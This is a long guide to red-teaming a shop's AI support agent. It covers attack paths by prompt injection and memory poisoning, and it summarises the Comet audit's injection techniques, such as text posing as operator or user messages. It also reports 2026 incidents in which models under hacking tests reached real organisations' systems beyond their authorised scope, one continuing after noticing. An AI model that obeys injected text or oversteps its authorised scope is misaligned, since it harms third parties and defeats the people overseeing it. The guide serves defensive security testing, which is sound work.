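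The last part is the hosting and the suppliers. In March 2026 a version of LiteLLM, a package that dozens of agent frameworks use to connect to language models, contained a backdoor. Help Net Security reports that it was downloaded nearly 47,000 times in the three hours it was available on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Packages from well-known suppliers can also be unsafe. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reported in November that two releases of Microsoft's official agent framework contained a credential stealer. An assessor can't inspect every package in two weeks, but they can find out whether the shop installs updates automatically and which suppliers could change the agent's code before anyone at the shop has looked at it.

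### Attack paths and the coverage table

The shop's agent takes in untrusted content from five sources: emails, attachments, support tickets, help articles and shipping results. It can take four consequential actions: open a customer record, issue a refund, send an email and save a note to memory. Opening a record counts because the agent's next reply could disclose it to the wrong person, and saving a note counts because the note can change later conversations. Any of the five inputs might lead to any of the four actions, so there are 20 attack paths.

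These are only the direct paths. An attacker's email could also make the agent save a note that triggers a refund the following week. Each of the five inputs could plant such a note, and the note could lead to any of the other three actions, which adds 15 delayed paths. The assessor doesn't need to test all 15 separately, because tests of the direct paths already show which inputs can plant a note, and three further tests that start from a planted note show what it can do later. At least one test should run the whole way from the input to the later action, because an input that can plant a note may not be able to plant one that triggers the action.

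The assessor ranks the paths by how easily an attacker can write to the input, how much harm the action does, and whether any code could block it. Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" is a quick way to start. It allows an agent without human approval to have at most two of three properties: exposure to untrusted input, access to sensitive systems or private data, and the ability to change something or communicate externally. The shop's agent has all three when it sends email or issues a refund of up to $200, so those paths rank high.

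The assessor should give more weight to the shop's own map than to general rankings of agent risks or records of real attacks. In December 2025, contributors to AIVSS ranked access control violations as the most severe of ten risks, but the average scores for the ten differed by at most 31% of the available range. Coding agents, which have different tools from a support agent, made up 28 of the 53 projects in OWASP's survey and account for most of the new attack data.

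Suppose the shop pays for ten tester-days. The assessor spends two on the inventory, configuration and boundaries, reserves one for following up unexpected findings, and needs one to write the report. That leaves six days for attacks, enough to test 12 of the 20 paths at half a day each.

| Untrusted input | Open another customer's record | Issue a refund | Send data to an outside address | Save a lasting note |
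|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's email | Test | Test | Test | Test |
| Attachment | Untested | Test | Test | Untested |
| Support ticket | Untested | Test | Untested | Untested |
| Help article | Untested | Untested | Test | Test |
| Shipping result | Untested | Test | Test | Test |

Emails get all four tests because anyone can send one. Attachments are tested for the two most directly harmful actions, since the harness may extract their text by a separate route that skips the email filter. Shipping results get three tests because engineers tend to trust a partner's data more than a stranger's email, even though strangers can write some of that data. Only staff and contractors can edit the help articles, but one poisoned article could reach every customer who asks the same question. If the shop's engineers say the harness treats tickets exactly like emails, one test is a reasonable check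 on that claim.

The assessor tests opening records only once because the lookup tool runs the same code whichever input prompted the request. With gray-box access, the assessor can also read that code. The four tests of sending data will also use the lookup tool, because the agent has to open a record before it can email the contents.

For an agent that nobody outside has tested before, spending half a day on each path, with the reserve day for paths where an attack nearly worked, seems better than spending a full day on each of the six worst. One successful attack is enough to show that a path is open, and an assessor who never tries a path can't find even an easy attack on it. Half a day may still be too little for some paths. Tailored attacks did far better than stock ones in CAISI's test, so someone more patient might still break a path that survives half a day of testing. On a later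 visit, when the client has fixed the easy problems, it makes more sense to spend longer on fewer paths.

The final report should keep the table, replace each "Test" with the result and the time spent, and leave the eight untested cells visible. A summary such as "60% coverage" would mislead, because the paths aren't equally dangerous. An untested path is a hypothesised risk, and the report should give the assessor's reason for not testing it.

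Some tests are excluded because the client hasn't authorised them, rather than for lack of time. Ajayi requires explicit written authorisation for tests on production systems or real users, for deliberately running up large costs, for destructive use of tools, for tricking staff and for attacks on third-party services, among others. The report lists any of these that the client doesn't authorise as exclusions, each with the reason, the name of the person who decided, and the part of the agent left unexamined.

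An exclusion should cover only what the reason for it requires. The shop can't authorise an attack on the shipping partner's servers, so these stay out of scope. But the assessor can replace the partner's tool with an imitation that returns hostile text, and see how the shop's agent reacts without touching the partner's systems. If the scope excluded the whole shipping integration, the shop would needlessly lose three of its 12 tests.

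### The OWASP Top 10 as a check for omissions

Once the assessor has drafted a scope from the agent's design, it helps to compare that scope with a list compiled by others. The most widely cited is the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which OWASP (2025) published in December 2025 with "2026" in its title. In its launch statement, OWASP says that over 100 people contributed and that the review board included members from NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute. The middle column below paraphrases the short definitions of each entry in Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI*.

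| Entry | What goes wrong | Where it appears in the shop's scope |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent goal hijack | Injected instructions or poisoned content redirect the agent | All 20 paths |
| ASI02 Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way | Refunds and outgoing email |
| ASI03 Identity and privilege abuse | An attacker exploits credentials or authority that the agent holds | Opening other customers' records |
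| ASI04 Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | Someone tampers with a third-party tool, package or update | Missing: only the shipping tool's results are in the table |
| ASI05 Unexpected code execution | The agent writes or runs code that causes harm | Missing: the program that opens attachments |
| ASI06 Memory and context poisoning | Corrupted stored text biases later actions | Saving a lasting note, and the delayed paths |
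| ASI07 Insecure inter-agent communication | An attacker forges, intercepts or alters messages between agents | Not applicable, unless the partner's tool is an agent |
| ASI08 Cascading failures | One fault spreads through connected agents and tools | Partly covered: a note or article that affects many customers |
| ASI09 Human–agent trust exploitation | A person trusts the agent and approves something unsafe or reveals a secret | Missing: approval of refunds above $200 |
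| ASI10 Rogue agents | The agent drifts from its purpose or falls under someone else's control | No path of its own: logs and shutdown |

The comparison shows three omissions from the table of 20 paths. The table covers only what the agent can do without approval, so it leaves out an attack that persuades a member of staff to approve a $5,000 refund. It also leaves out altered tool descriptions and packages, and attachments that exploit the program that opens them. The shop and the assessor can now decide whether to add tests for these or list them as exclusions.

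*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (2025), led by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, cites a real incident for six of its ten entries. For goal hijacking, it cites EchoLeak, in which, according to Berenstein, a hostile email made Microsoft 365 Copilot send out confidential messages without the user clicking anything. It cites none for privilege abuse, communication between agents, cascading failures or misplaced human trust. Those four may still matter, but an assessor with little time could reasonably look at the shop's own design before deciding how much effort each deserves.

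The OWASP Top 10 doesn't work as the scope of a test, although some clients ask for it. Its entries describe kinds of failure, not the places in a particular system where they could occur. If a hostile email to the shop produces a refund, the assessor could tick goal hijacking, tool misuse and privilege abuse after testing one path out of 20. The entries also overlap. AIVSS maps each entry to three of its own risk categories, and OWASP links prompt injection to six of the ten, according to Help Net Security. An assessor could therefore tick more than half the list by attacking a single input.

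Rogue agents are particularly hard to assess. AIVSS describes them as what emerges when access control, traceability and goal enforcement all fail, rather than as a separate vulnerability. The assessor can test those controls, but no single attack can show whether the shop's agent might go rogue.

OWASP's separate Top 10 for LLM Applications is narrower. The project's leaders say it covers the model as a component of an application, and that risks belong on the agentic list once the model has tools and memory and its actions have consequences (Help Net Security, *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10*, 2026). An assessor should still check the scope against both lists, because only the LLM list has separate entries for hidden context and vector stores.

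The report should state which edition of OWASP's agentic Top 10 the assessor used. As of 2 December 2026, OWASP listed the December 2025 edition as current. OWASP (2026) updated its LLM list during the year and mapped it to that edition, and in November it published *Securing Agentic Applications V2*, a companion guide for builders and defenders. OWASP launched the first agentic list at a London summit and has scheduled another London summit for 9 December 2026, so a client should check for a new edition before signing a scope that refers to the list.

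### The review of the Comet browser

*Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet*, published by the security firm Trail of Bits in February 2026, is one of the few public accounts of a paid assessment of an AI agent. The AI company Perplexity hired the firm to test its Comet browser before launch, and the audit took place in April 2025. The AI assistant in Comet's sidebar can read the current page and the browsing history, and it can operate the browser much as a person would, so it can act inside any website where the user is logged in.

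Trail of Bits first mapped the system into two trust zones. The user's machine held browser profiles, cookies and browsing data, and Perplexity's servers hosted the chat and agent sessions. The testers then found that the assistant's tools, which could fetch web pages, control the browser and search its history, created data paths between the two zones. An attacker who could influence the assistant might use these paths to take private data from a logged-in session or to act in the user's name.

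The testers assumed an ordinary situation, in which the user asks the assistant to summarise a web page that an attacker controls. They found four techniques for injecting instructions through the page:

- text that posed as directions for summarising the page;
- text that posed as a security check the assistant had to complete;
- text that posed as a message from the system's operator;
- text that posed as a request from the user.

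They built five exploits from these, three of which combined two techniques. All five sent content from the user's Gmail account to the attacker's server. In one, the first page carried a forged message in which the user appeared to give permission to share personal data, and a second page relied on that permission. A tester who tried each page separately might have missed the attack.

In one exploit, the assistant obeyed a forged system warning that contained accidental spelling mistakes. When the testers corrected the spelling, the assistant recognised the warning as fraudulent and ignored it. Such effects are hard to predict, so an assessor should hesitate to mark an attack path as safe just because one wording failed.

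The review is a good model for the early steps of scoping. The testers looked for routes between the trust zones before they wrote any attacks, and they followed each attack through to stolen data. The public account is limited evidence of coverage, though, because all five exploits would fall in the same cell of a table like the shop's, where the input is a web page and the action is sending private data to an outside server. The firm's map also included the possibility that an attacker could act in the user's name, for example by sending messages, but the post describes no exploit that attempts this.

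The post also gives no success rates. It says the assistant "often" followed some of the injected instructions, which could mean nine times in ten or one time in three. It doesn't rate the severity of the findings, name the model version, say how long the testers worked, or list the attacks that failed. Perplexity's security lead says in the post that the work helped the company close the gaps before launch, but the post includes no retest results and refers readers to Perplexity's publications for the fixes. Brave, which makes a rival browser, tested Comet separately after the launch and also found injection weaknesses.

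These omissions are normal in a post that partly advertises a firm's services, and Perplexity presumably received a fuller report. A company can learn a lot from the post about how to copy the method, but it would need the missing details to decide whether to let its staff use Comet.

### How scopes fail

The most common mistake is to test only the chat box. It's the easiest part to reach, and many automated tools can send it thousands of messages without any setup. At the shop, the nearest equivalent is to test only the text of customers' emails, which covers four of the 20 paths however many emails the assessor sends. The other 16 start from content that arrives by a different route and may bypass the filters on the main channel.

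Testing on a copy can produce wrong results if its permissions differ from the live system's. Suppose the database key in the shop's test system opens only ten invented customers' records, and the assessor tries to make the agent fetch another customer's record. The attempt fails because of the key's limits, and the assessor reports that the agent can't reach other customers' records, even though the production key opens every record. If the engineers instead gave the test copy generous permissions for convenience, the assessor may report an attack that the live system would block. The assessor should compare the two systems' permissions line by line before testing starts, correct the differences that matter, and list the rest beside the results they affect.

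Other scopes cover every component but miss attacks that combine them, because different people test each part separately. One tester confirms that the refund tool rejects amounts above $200. Another confirms that the memory stores and returns notes accurately. A third finds that the model usually refuses when a stranger asks for money. All three results are correct, but an attacker's email might still get the agent to save a note saying that a certain customer is entitled to refunds without proof of purchase. When that customer writes in a week later, the agent treats the note as the shop's own information and pays $200.

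Infosecurity Magazine's *Turning the OWASP Agentic Top 10 into Operational AI Security* argues that the most damaging cases often involve an agent doing something it had permission to do. That fits this example, where saving a note and paying a $200 refund are both routine. Finding such attacks requires a scope that makes somebody responsible for following the path across all the components, from the attacker's text to the money leaving the account.

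## Getting permission and testing without causing harm

If an attack on the shop's live agent works, real money leaves the account or a stranger receives a customer's record. Breaking into a computer without permission is also a crime in most countries, whatever the assessor intended. So before the first attack, the assessor needs written permission from everyone whose systems the test will attack, and a plan to keep the effects away from real customers.

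### Who can give permission

Under the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, access is unauthorised unless the person is entitled to control access to the system or has consent from someone who is. The shop controls its harness, database and help articles, so it can consent to attacks on those. It only rents the model and the shipping tool, and a contract to use a service doesn't include the right to let someone else attack it. The provider's servers also handle other companies' data.

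| System | Who can authorise an attack on it | What the assessor can do without asking that owner |
|---|---|---|
| Harness, refund tool, customer database, memory | The shop | Anything, once the shop has agreed to it in writing |
| Hosted model | The model provider | Send hostile text through the shop's account, if the provider's terms allow it |
| Shipping partner's tool | The partner | Replace the tool with an imitation |
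| Payment and email services | The companies that run them | Refund test orders and email test addresses, as in ordinary use |
| Cloud hosting | The hosting company | Test the shop's own servers, within the company's published rules |

The hosted model causes the most confusion about permission. When the assessor emails hidden instructions to the shop's agent, the provider's service processes text as it normally does. Trying to read another company's traffic on the provider's servers would be an attack on the provider. But even the email test can break the provider's terms, for example if they forbid customers to bypass safety measures or send automated traffic in bulk. The provider may also mistake the test for abuse and suspend the shop's account, which would take the live support agent offline. The assessor should save a dated copy of the terms, ask the provider in writing about anything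 unclear, and use a separate account for testing if the provider allows one.

Many technology companies publish a safe-harbour policy, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who look for flaws in good faith and follow certain rules. These policies are mainly for people who test a company's products uninvited, and they help less with a paid assessment. Each policy binds only the company that issued it, so a model provider's policy doesn't protect the assessor from the shipping partner. The provider's policy may also require the assessor to tell the provider about flaws that the shop's contract requires them to keep confidential. In the US, the Department of Justice has told prosecutors since 2022 not to charge good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law, but a company can still sue.

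Some tests require a provider to lower its safeguards, which takes separate permission. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, can switch off developers' filters because it is a trusted partner. OpenAI (2026) announced in August that it would review how it agrees on scope with outside testers and how it assesses their requests for internet access or lowered safeguards. The shop's assessor does not need to ask for lowered safeguards, because the filters are part of the deployed configuration and should stay on during the test.

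The written authorisation should identify the systems by address and account, and list the testers, the dates and hours, the permitted kinds of attack and the exclusions. It also needs signatures from people with authority over those systems. If the product manager who commissions the test has no authority over the payment account, for example, someone from finance has to sign too. If the assessor finds an unexpected system during the test, it stays off limits until its owner agrees in writing.

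### Where to run the tests

The assessor can attack a staging copy of the agent (a separate version that customers don't use), the production system through test accounts, or the production system with live data.

| Environment | What a successful attack proves | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Staging copy | The copy is vulnerable, and so is the live agent if the two match | Wrong conclusions if they differ; real harm if the copy holds real data or working production keys |
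| Production with test accounts | The live agent, with its real permissions, obeyed an attacker | Real payments and emails; planted text that spreads to real customers |
| Production with live data | An attacker can reach real records, including through flaws that depend on the data itself | Exposure of people who never agreed to the test, and harm that nobody can undo |

Staging is the right place for most of the work because the assessor can repeat an attack and restore the system afterwards. Ajayi recommends inert tools and dry-run modes, in which a tool records a request without carrying it out. These are safe but prove less, since a dry-run refund tool shows that the agent requested a refund, but not whether the real payment service would have approved it.

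Testing in production with test accounts is best for confirming the few worst findings. Text planted through a test account can still reach real customers through the shared memory. Tests of memory and help articles should stay on the staging copy unless the shop can isolate the planted text.

Testing with real records is rarely worth the risk, because an invented record in the production database, behind the same permissions, is nearly as good evidence of harm. A search index that mixes up customers with similar names might be an exception, because a few invented records may not reproduce the fault. Even then, the assessor should only read data and should stop after the first real record.

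While drawing the scope, the assessor compared the staging copy's permissions with the live system's. Four more steps check the rest of the configuration:

1. Export the model version, standing instructions, tool definitions, filters and approval rules from both systems on the same day, and compare a hash of each file. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character.
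2. Call the tools directly, without the model, and make requests that they should refuse, such as a $201 refund on a test order without approval. Both systems should respond in the same way.
3. Send the same 20 ordinary customer questions to both agents and compare the tools they call. Their wording will vary even if the configurations are identical.
4. Repeat the comparison on the last day, in case anything has changed.

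If an attack works repeatedly on staging and never in production, the assessor should look for a difference these checks missed before telling the shop it is safe.

### Safeguards before, during and after the test

No safeguard should depend on the control under test. When the assessor tests whether the refund tool enforces its $200 limit, the shop can't rely on that limit to protect its money.

The first job is to create the two test customers and one test staff member that the assessor asked for earlier, with invented orders and payment cards that the shop controls. The shop's accountants need a list of these accounts so they can exclude them from the sales figures. The accounts shouldn't have names like "Security Test 1", because the names are part of the model's input and might change its behavior. The accounts' passwords and keys should expire on the last day.

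Next, the assessor plants canaries, which are harmless, marked data that stand in for valuable data. One might be an invented customer with a unique phone number. A successful attack then exposes the canary instead of a real person's details, and finding the canary elsewhere proves the leak.

The assessor or the shop should also control everywhere an attack might send something, including email addresses, web servers and payment cards. A made-up email address may belong to a real person, so the assessor can buy a cheap domain and use only addresses on it.

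Limits on outbound traffic protect strangers if an attack goes somewhere unexpected. On the staging copy, the email server should deliver only to the agreed addresses, and the firewall should block and log every other connection. In production, real customers still need replies, so the shop has to apply these limits to the test accounts alone.

Spending needs a limit for similar reasons. If the assessor runs each of the four refund tests in the coverage table 25 times and every attempt pays out $200, the shop loses $20,000 until it recovers the money. A $500 limit set in the payment account, outside the agent's control, would cap that loss. The shop's account with the model provider needs its own limit, since an agent stuck in a loop can run up a large bill without issuing any refunds.

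Both sides should agree beforehand on what stops the test. For the shop, the conditions would include:

- a real customer's data appearing in any result;
- a message or connection reaching a destination that isn't on the list;
- spending reaching its limit;
- the logs or alarms failing;
- signs that a real attacker is active at the same time.

Either side can stop the test, and both must agree before it restarts.

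Someone at the shop with the authority to revoke the agent's keys has to be on call whenever the test is running. The assessor should call that person's number before the first attack to make sure it works. If the shop wants to see whether its security staff notice the attacks, it can tell the person on call about the test but not the rest of the team.

After the test, the assessor saves the evidence and removes everything it planted, which is much easier if it logged each ticket, article and note when creating it. Memory entries are the hardest to find because the agent may have reworded an attacker's text, so a search for the original phrase would miss it. Restoring the memory from a copy made before the test is safer. In production, where restoring it would also delete real customers' notes, someone has to read every entry the agent saved from a test account.

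If the assessor sees a real customer's record, they should note which record it was and how they reached it, copy no more than they need, and tell the shop the same day, because the shop may have a legal duty to report the exposure. The assessor needs to encrypt everything they keep, limit access to a few people and set a deletion date. Ajayi also forbids sending the client's data, credentials or evidence to an outside service unless the written rules and data-processing terms allow it. This restriction covers the common shortcut of pasting transcripts into another company's AI model to ask whether an attack worked.

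### Tests that reached real systems in 2026

Between April and July 2026, AI models being tested for hacking ability acted against real companies and people outside the tests. In these tests, which were not assessments of business agents, the testers told a model to break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden data.

Anthropic disclosed the first group of cases on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The tests involved an environment from Irregular, a firm that tests advanced models before release. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access. Both companies believed this, but the machines were online. In the most serious incident, the models reached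 a database with several hundred rows of production data. Anthropic managed to contact two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

Irregular also wrongly assumed that nobody was using the name of a fictional company in one test. Its background check had missed a real domain with the same name, according to its *Addressing Recent Incidents*. Irregular traces the problem to a single test scenario, but Anthropic describes three and mentions the shared name in only one, so the open internet connection looks like the more important failure. Irregular's chief executive said in November that the isolation controls had not been configured for the tests, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*.

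Three other developers had similar cases with Irregular. OpenAI said on 4 August that its models had also reached a real website after being told they had no internet access. Meta confirmed its case to Fortune (2026) two days later. According to Hindustan Times' *Meta's AI model 'hacked' another company's systems during testing*, Meta blamed a configuration error by Irregular and said its model had exploited a flaw in a third party's service. The company promised a full account once it had the facts.

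Google confirmed on 18 September that Gemini had accessed the systems of three companies during a test in May. Heather Adkins, its vice president of security engineering, said the model believed the websites were part of the authorised environment (Xinhua, *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test*, 2026). Google said the incidents did no damage and that it didn't regard them as misalignment, where a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend.

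AISI's case was different because it had deliberately given agents internet access so they could download tools. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise across seven models. In ten runs, AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. AISI had assumed that models with safety training wouldn't need explicit rules for using the internet. It had accepted the risk with earlier models and, by its own account, didn't revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. It found no real-world harm from the actions, but said that in several cases this depended on alert people rather than a technical barrier.

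### What carries over to a business agent

The shop's agent is quite different from these models because it can take only four kinds of action and nobody has told it to break into anything. A human tester who sends it hostile emails is unlikely to gain access to a database belonging to someone outside the test.

The comparison is much closer when the assessor uses an AI agent to write and launch the attacks. The assessor then has to control a second agent, which is designed to keep looking for a way in. AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP05 Regular security assessments and red teaming* recommends using automated tools that carry out whole chains of attacks, alongside human testers, but Amazon sells such a tool and so has a commercial interest in the recommendation.

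The incidents don't give a usable estimate of how often such an agent will leave its test. It happened in six of Anthropic's runs, or one in 23,501, and in ten of AISI's, or about one in 12. AISI ran a hard exercise with the internet deliberately open, while Anthropic counted a much wider range of tests. But even at Anthropic's rate, an assessor who made 1,000 independent automated runs would have about a 4% chance of at least one breach, which is high enough to justify spending an hour checking the network.

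To check the isolation before the first run, someone logs in to the machine that will run the testing agent, tries to open an outside website and confirms that the attempt fails. A person from the shop should watch, because at Irregular each side believed the isolation was in place. The firewall should then allow only the addresses the test needs. If the agent needs extra software, the assessor can install it beforehand and then close the connection, which removes AISI's reason for leaving the internet open.

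Telling the agent where it may go is useful but not enough to keep it there. Irregular's instructions included the internal addresses of the simulated target, and AISI's instructions listed the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, according to OpenAI. Models in both tests still went elsewhere. Anthropic thinks its models probably wouldn't have used the internet if the prompt had clearly stated the scope. That may be right, and a clear prompt takes little effort to write, but like the support agent's standing instructions, it can't block the agent's access to anything.

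The assessor shouldn't count on the agent to stop itself. Google says Gemini stopped in all three cases, according to The Brussels Times' *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test*. But one of Anthropic's older models recognised that it had reached a real system and carried on.

AISI suspects that near-impossible tasks push models toward breaking rules. In some of its runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed without going beyond the intended scope, though some agents broke rules even when they had a legitimate solution. Security assessments include many impossible tasks because some of the client's controls work. For example, if the code blocks every refund to a new card, an agent told to keep trying until it gets one has no permitted way to finish. The assessor should limit the number of attempts and tell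 the agent that "no route found" is an acceptable result.

Someone also has to watch the test while it runs. The unsanctioned actions in AISI's test began on 25 July. Its general security monitoring raised the alarm on 28 July, and staff stopped everything within an hour. Irregular says that monitoring such tests is hard because legitimate attacks also look suspicious. Monitoring is easier for the shop's assessor, who can stop the test at any connection to an address that isn't on the list, whatever the connection contains.

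An invented domain name may also turn out to belong to someone. Irregular now recommends checking invented names before every run, because people register new domains all the time. An assessor can avoid the problem by using names that end in .test or .example, which internet standards reserve so that nobody can register them. If the agent might recognise those as fake, the assessor can buy a realistic domain.

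When agents do the testing, the assessor should reset the environment between runs instead of leaving clean-up until the end. In AISI's exercise, later agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. Anything left over from one run may spread the damage and distort the next result.

Irregular defends internet access in some of its tests by arguing that real attackers use the internet and that cutting it off makes a test less realistic. That argument is reasonable for measuring how far a model could take a hacking campaign, but weaker for the shop, which wants to know what its own agent does with hostile content. The assessor can supply that content and a server to receive stolen data without connecting the test to the rest of the internet. An agent that browses the web as part of its job would need more, such as copies of a few dozen sites.

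The contract should also set a deadline for the assessor to report accidents. On 7 August, Irregular wouldn't say whether its other clients were affected (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google's confirmation came six weeks later, although Irregular says it had told the relevant developers in late July. The shop could ask for notice within 24 hours of any action outside the agreed scope, and of any fault found at another client that might have affected its own test. It should also agree who will tell the owners of any outside system that the test reaches, since they may not know that anything happened.

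## What counts as proof

By the end of testing, the assessor has transcripts in which the agent followed a stranger's instructions, alerts from a scanner, a worrying line in a configuration file, and suspicions that nobody had time to investigate. Each item needs a status that shows whether the assessor demonstrated it or inferred it, because readers will otherwise tend to believe all of them equally.

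### Three statuses and six questions

- Validated finding: the assessor produced the harmful effect, confirmed it from a source independent of the agent, and reproduced it in a stated configuration.
- Partly demonstrated finding: the assessor showed some steps of the attack path on this system and inferred the others.
- Hypothesised risk: the assessor argues for the weakness from the design, documents or analogy with other systems, and has shown no step of the attack on this one.

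No standards body has adopted these labels. They combine rules that appear separately in published methods. For example, Ajayi counts a scanner's alert as confirmed only after a person has verified it, and *AgentXploit* (Liang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) counts an attack only when a program outside the testing agent confirms its effect.

Six questions decide the status:

| Question | What a validated finding needs | A typical shortfall |
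|---|---|---|
| Where does the attacker start? | A position that a real attacker could hold, such as anyone who can email the shop | The tester edited the agent's memory directly |
| Is the attack path complete? | Every step from the attacker's text to the harm, in one continuous attack | One test planted a note, and another began with a note the tester wrote |
| What effect did the assessor observe? | A refund, a leaked record or some other concrete result | The model agreed to issue a refund |
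| What confirmed the effect? | A source that the agent can't write to | The agent reported that it had succeeded |
| Did it happen again? | At least one more success from a clean start | The attack worked once and never again |
| Does the configuration match? | The version that customers use, or a list of the differences | The test copy ran an older model |

If any answer is inadequate, the finding is partly demonstrated at best. If no step of the attack happened on the client's system, the finding is a hypothesised risk.

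A model's replies vary from run to run, so an attack that succeeds once may not succeed again. A single checked success proves that the harm occurred, but not that the hostile text caused it, since something left over from an earlier run might have done so. An attack that never works again from a clean start should therefore stay rated as partly demonstrated, with its full record attached. The assessor can also run a control, such as the same attachment without the hostile lines. If the agent still emails out a stranger's record, something other than those lines is causing the harm, and a repair aimed at prompt injection wouldn't fix it.

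A finding can also have one status for the staging copy and another for the live agent. If an attack works on the copy but the live system has an extra email filter, the finding is validated for the copy and only partly demonstrated for the live agent, because the assessor is inferring that the attack would get past the filter.

### Which methods produce which evidence

Tencent's Zhuque Lab makes AI-Infra-Guard, an open-source tool for testing agents. The lab's June 2026 report on it, *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng et al.), distinguishes four classes of evidence and matches each to a layer of the system. Signature evidence is a known pattern that a tester can observe from outside, such as a version number or an exposed file. Semantic evidence comes from working out what code or text means. Behavioural evidence comes from interacting with the running agent, and statistical evidence comes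 from combining many trials.

| Layer | Evidence | Method | Example at the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure, such as servers and gateways | Signature | A scanner compares responses with fixed rules | The harness's server gives any visitor a file containing a key |
| Tools, such as MCP servers and add-on packages | Semantic | A language model reads the code and tool descriptions | The refund tool's code never checks the $200 limit |
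| Behaviour of the running agent | Behavioural | A tester, or a testing agent, converses with it over several turns | The agent gives one test customer another's address |
| Model | Statistical | A program sends many attacks and another model judges the replies | The model obeys disguised instructions in a measured share of attempts |

Yang and colleagues argue that a method is valid only if it can produce the class of evidence that the claim requires. No amount of scanning can show whether the shop's agent follows instructions in a hostile attachment. Reading the refund tool's code can establish that it checks the amount on every route through the code, which no number of conversations with the agent could do. They recommend the cheapest method that would be sufficient.

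Signature evidence can validate a finding when the effect is simple, while behavioural evidence often shows only part of an attack path, so the class of evidence doesn't determine a finding's status. Yang and colleagues recognise this problem in their own scanner and sort its infrastructure findings into three groups.

A verified finding comes from a rule that tries the dangerous request and examines the response. One rule asks a server for the files where agents commonly keep their settings, and fires only if the server returns a well-formed settings file. A related rule requires an actual credential. The paper calls such a match close to proof. If the scanner retrieves a live key from the shop's server twice, and an engineer confirms it is real, the assessor has a validated finding.

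A version-based finding means that the scanner read a version number and found it in the range that a public advisory lists as vulnerable. Of the scanner's 1,443 vulnerability rules, 1,356 work this way. Such a finding doesn't show that an attacker can reach the flaw, and the supplier may have patched it without changing the version number. Without further testing, the finding is a hypothesised risk.

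An inferred finding is supported by even less evidence, because the rule fires as soon as the scanner recognises the product. Only 87 rules are written this way, but the scanner also reports a version-based rule when it can't determine the version, so a scan could contain many more inferred findings than those 87 rules would produce.

The scanner can also miss a vulnerable package, because it treats the label "latest" as higher than any version number. If the shop installed a package under that label a year ago and never updated it, a rule for versions below 0.8 wouldn't flag it, even if the installed version was in that range. The assessor should ask for the actual version before accepting a clean result.

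### What a single success proves

Yang and colleagues treat behavioural evidence as sufficient for claims about an agent's behaviour, and reserve statistical evidence for claims about the model. This is right for one purpose, showing that a weakness exists. If a canary from another customer's record arrives in the assessor's mailbox, the shop has a weakness, however often the agent later refuses. Engineers can start repairing it straight away.

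A single success doesn't show how often the attack works, though. The shop's agent contains a model, so its behaviour is statistical, as the model's is. An attack that works half the time and one that works once in 200 attempts look the same after the first success. AI-Infra-Guard stops looking for a type of finding as soon as it confirms one instance. This saves money, because each message to a hosted agent costs money, but the shop can't tell which of two confirmed attacks is more reliable and has no success rate to compare with the results of a retest.

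Behavioural evidence is weaker still when no attack succeeds. An attack that works 30% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of failing three times in a row (0.7³ = 34%). A testing tool may also have skipped the relevant test. AI-Infra-Guard identifies an agent's capabilities by conversing with it, and sends at most one light probe when a capability seems to be absent. If the shop's agent didn't mention its persistent memory, AI-Infra-Guard might hardly test that memory. A gray-box assessor can avoid this by starting from the client's list of the agent's tools.

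The tool's test for indirect injection also covers only part of the attack. It pastes a mock document into a chat message, with a hidden instruction to end the reply with a certain marker. If the marker appears, the model has obeyed text it should only have summarised. But the test skips the program that extracts text from real attachments at the shop, and printing a marker does no harm. The result would therefore be a partly demonstrated finding, which the assessor could complete by sending a real attachment and trying to cause a real leak of invented data.

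### Checking that the effect happened

A tester's own attacks will fill the logs with alarming text. Yang and colleagues' rule is to "analyze the result, not the input". If a tester sends a message containing a database attack, a reply containing the database's contents is evidence of a flaw, provided that the contents are real. The message itself is not evidence, because the tester wrote it, and neither is a reply that merely repeats it.

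That last condition matters because a language model can make up data. If a tester asks the shop's agent for all customers' orders, it may write a convincing list of orders that don't exist. Yang and colleagues rate evidence for this kind of attack as subjective, since someone has to know whose data the reply contains. A canary, such as an invented customer with a unique phone number, largely solves the problem because the agent is extremely unlikely to produce that number by chance.

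| Evidence | What it shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A canary arrives at an address the assessor controls | The data left the shop | The assessor's own tools sent it, or the canary was also in the attack text |
| The payment or customer database changes | The action took effect | Another tester or a scheduled job made the change |
| The harness records a tool call | The model requested the action and the harness passed it on | The tool refused the request, or ran in dry-run mode |
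| The agent reports what it did | The model wrote that sentence | The model described an action that never took place, or left out one that did |
| A second model judges that the attack worked | The transcript resembles a success | The judge never saw the database, or the hostile text influenced it |

The best evidence usually combines two of the first three rows. For a leaked record, the assessor would want the canary in the mailbox, which proves the harm, and the tool calls that fetched and sent it, which show the engineers how the leak happened.

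Yang and colleagues use a similar check to test whether an attacker can make an agent fetch web pages. They put a secret token on a page they control, ask the agent in various ways to read that page, and confirm the weakness only if the token appears in the reply. The token must not appear in the request, or the agent could repeat it from there. An assessor should also read the web server's log, because an agent might fetch the page without mentioning the token, and a request to an internal address could do damage even if the attacker never sees the response.

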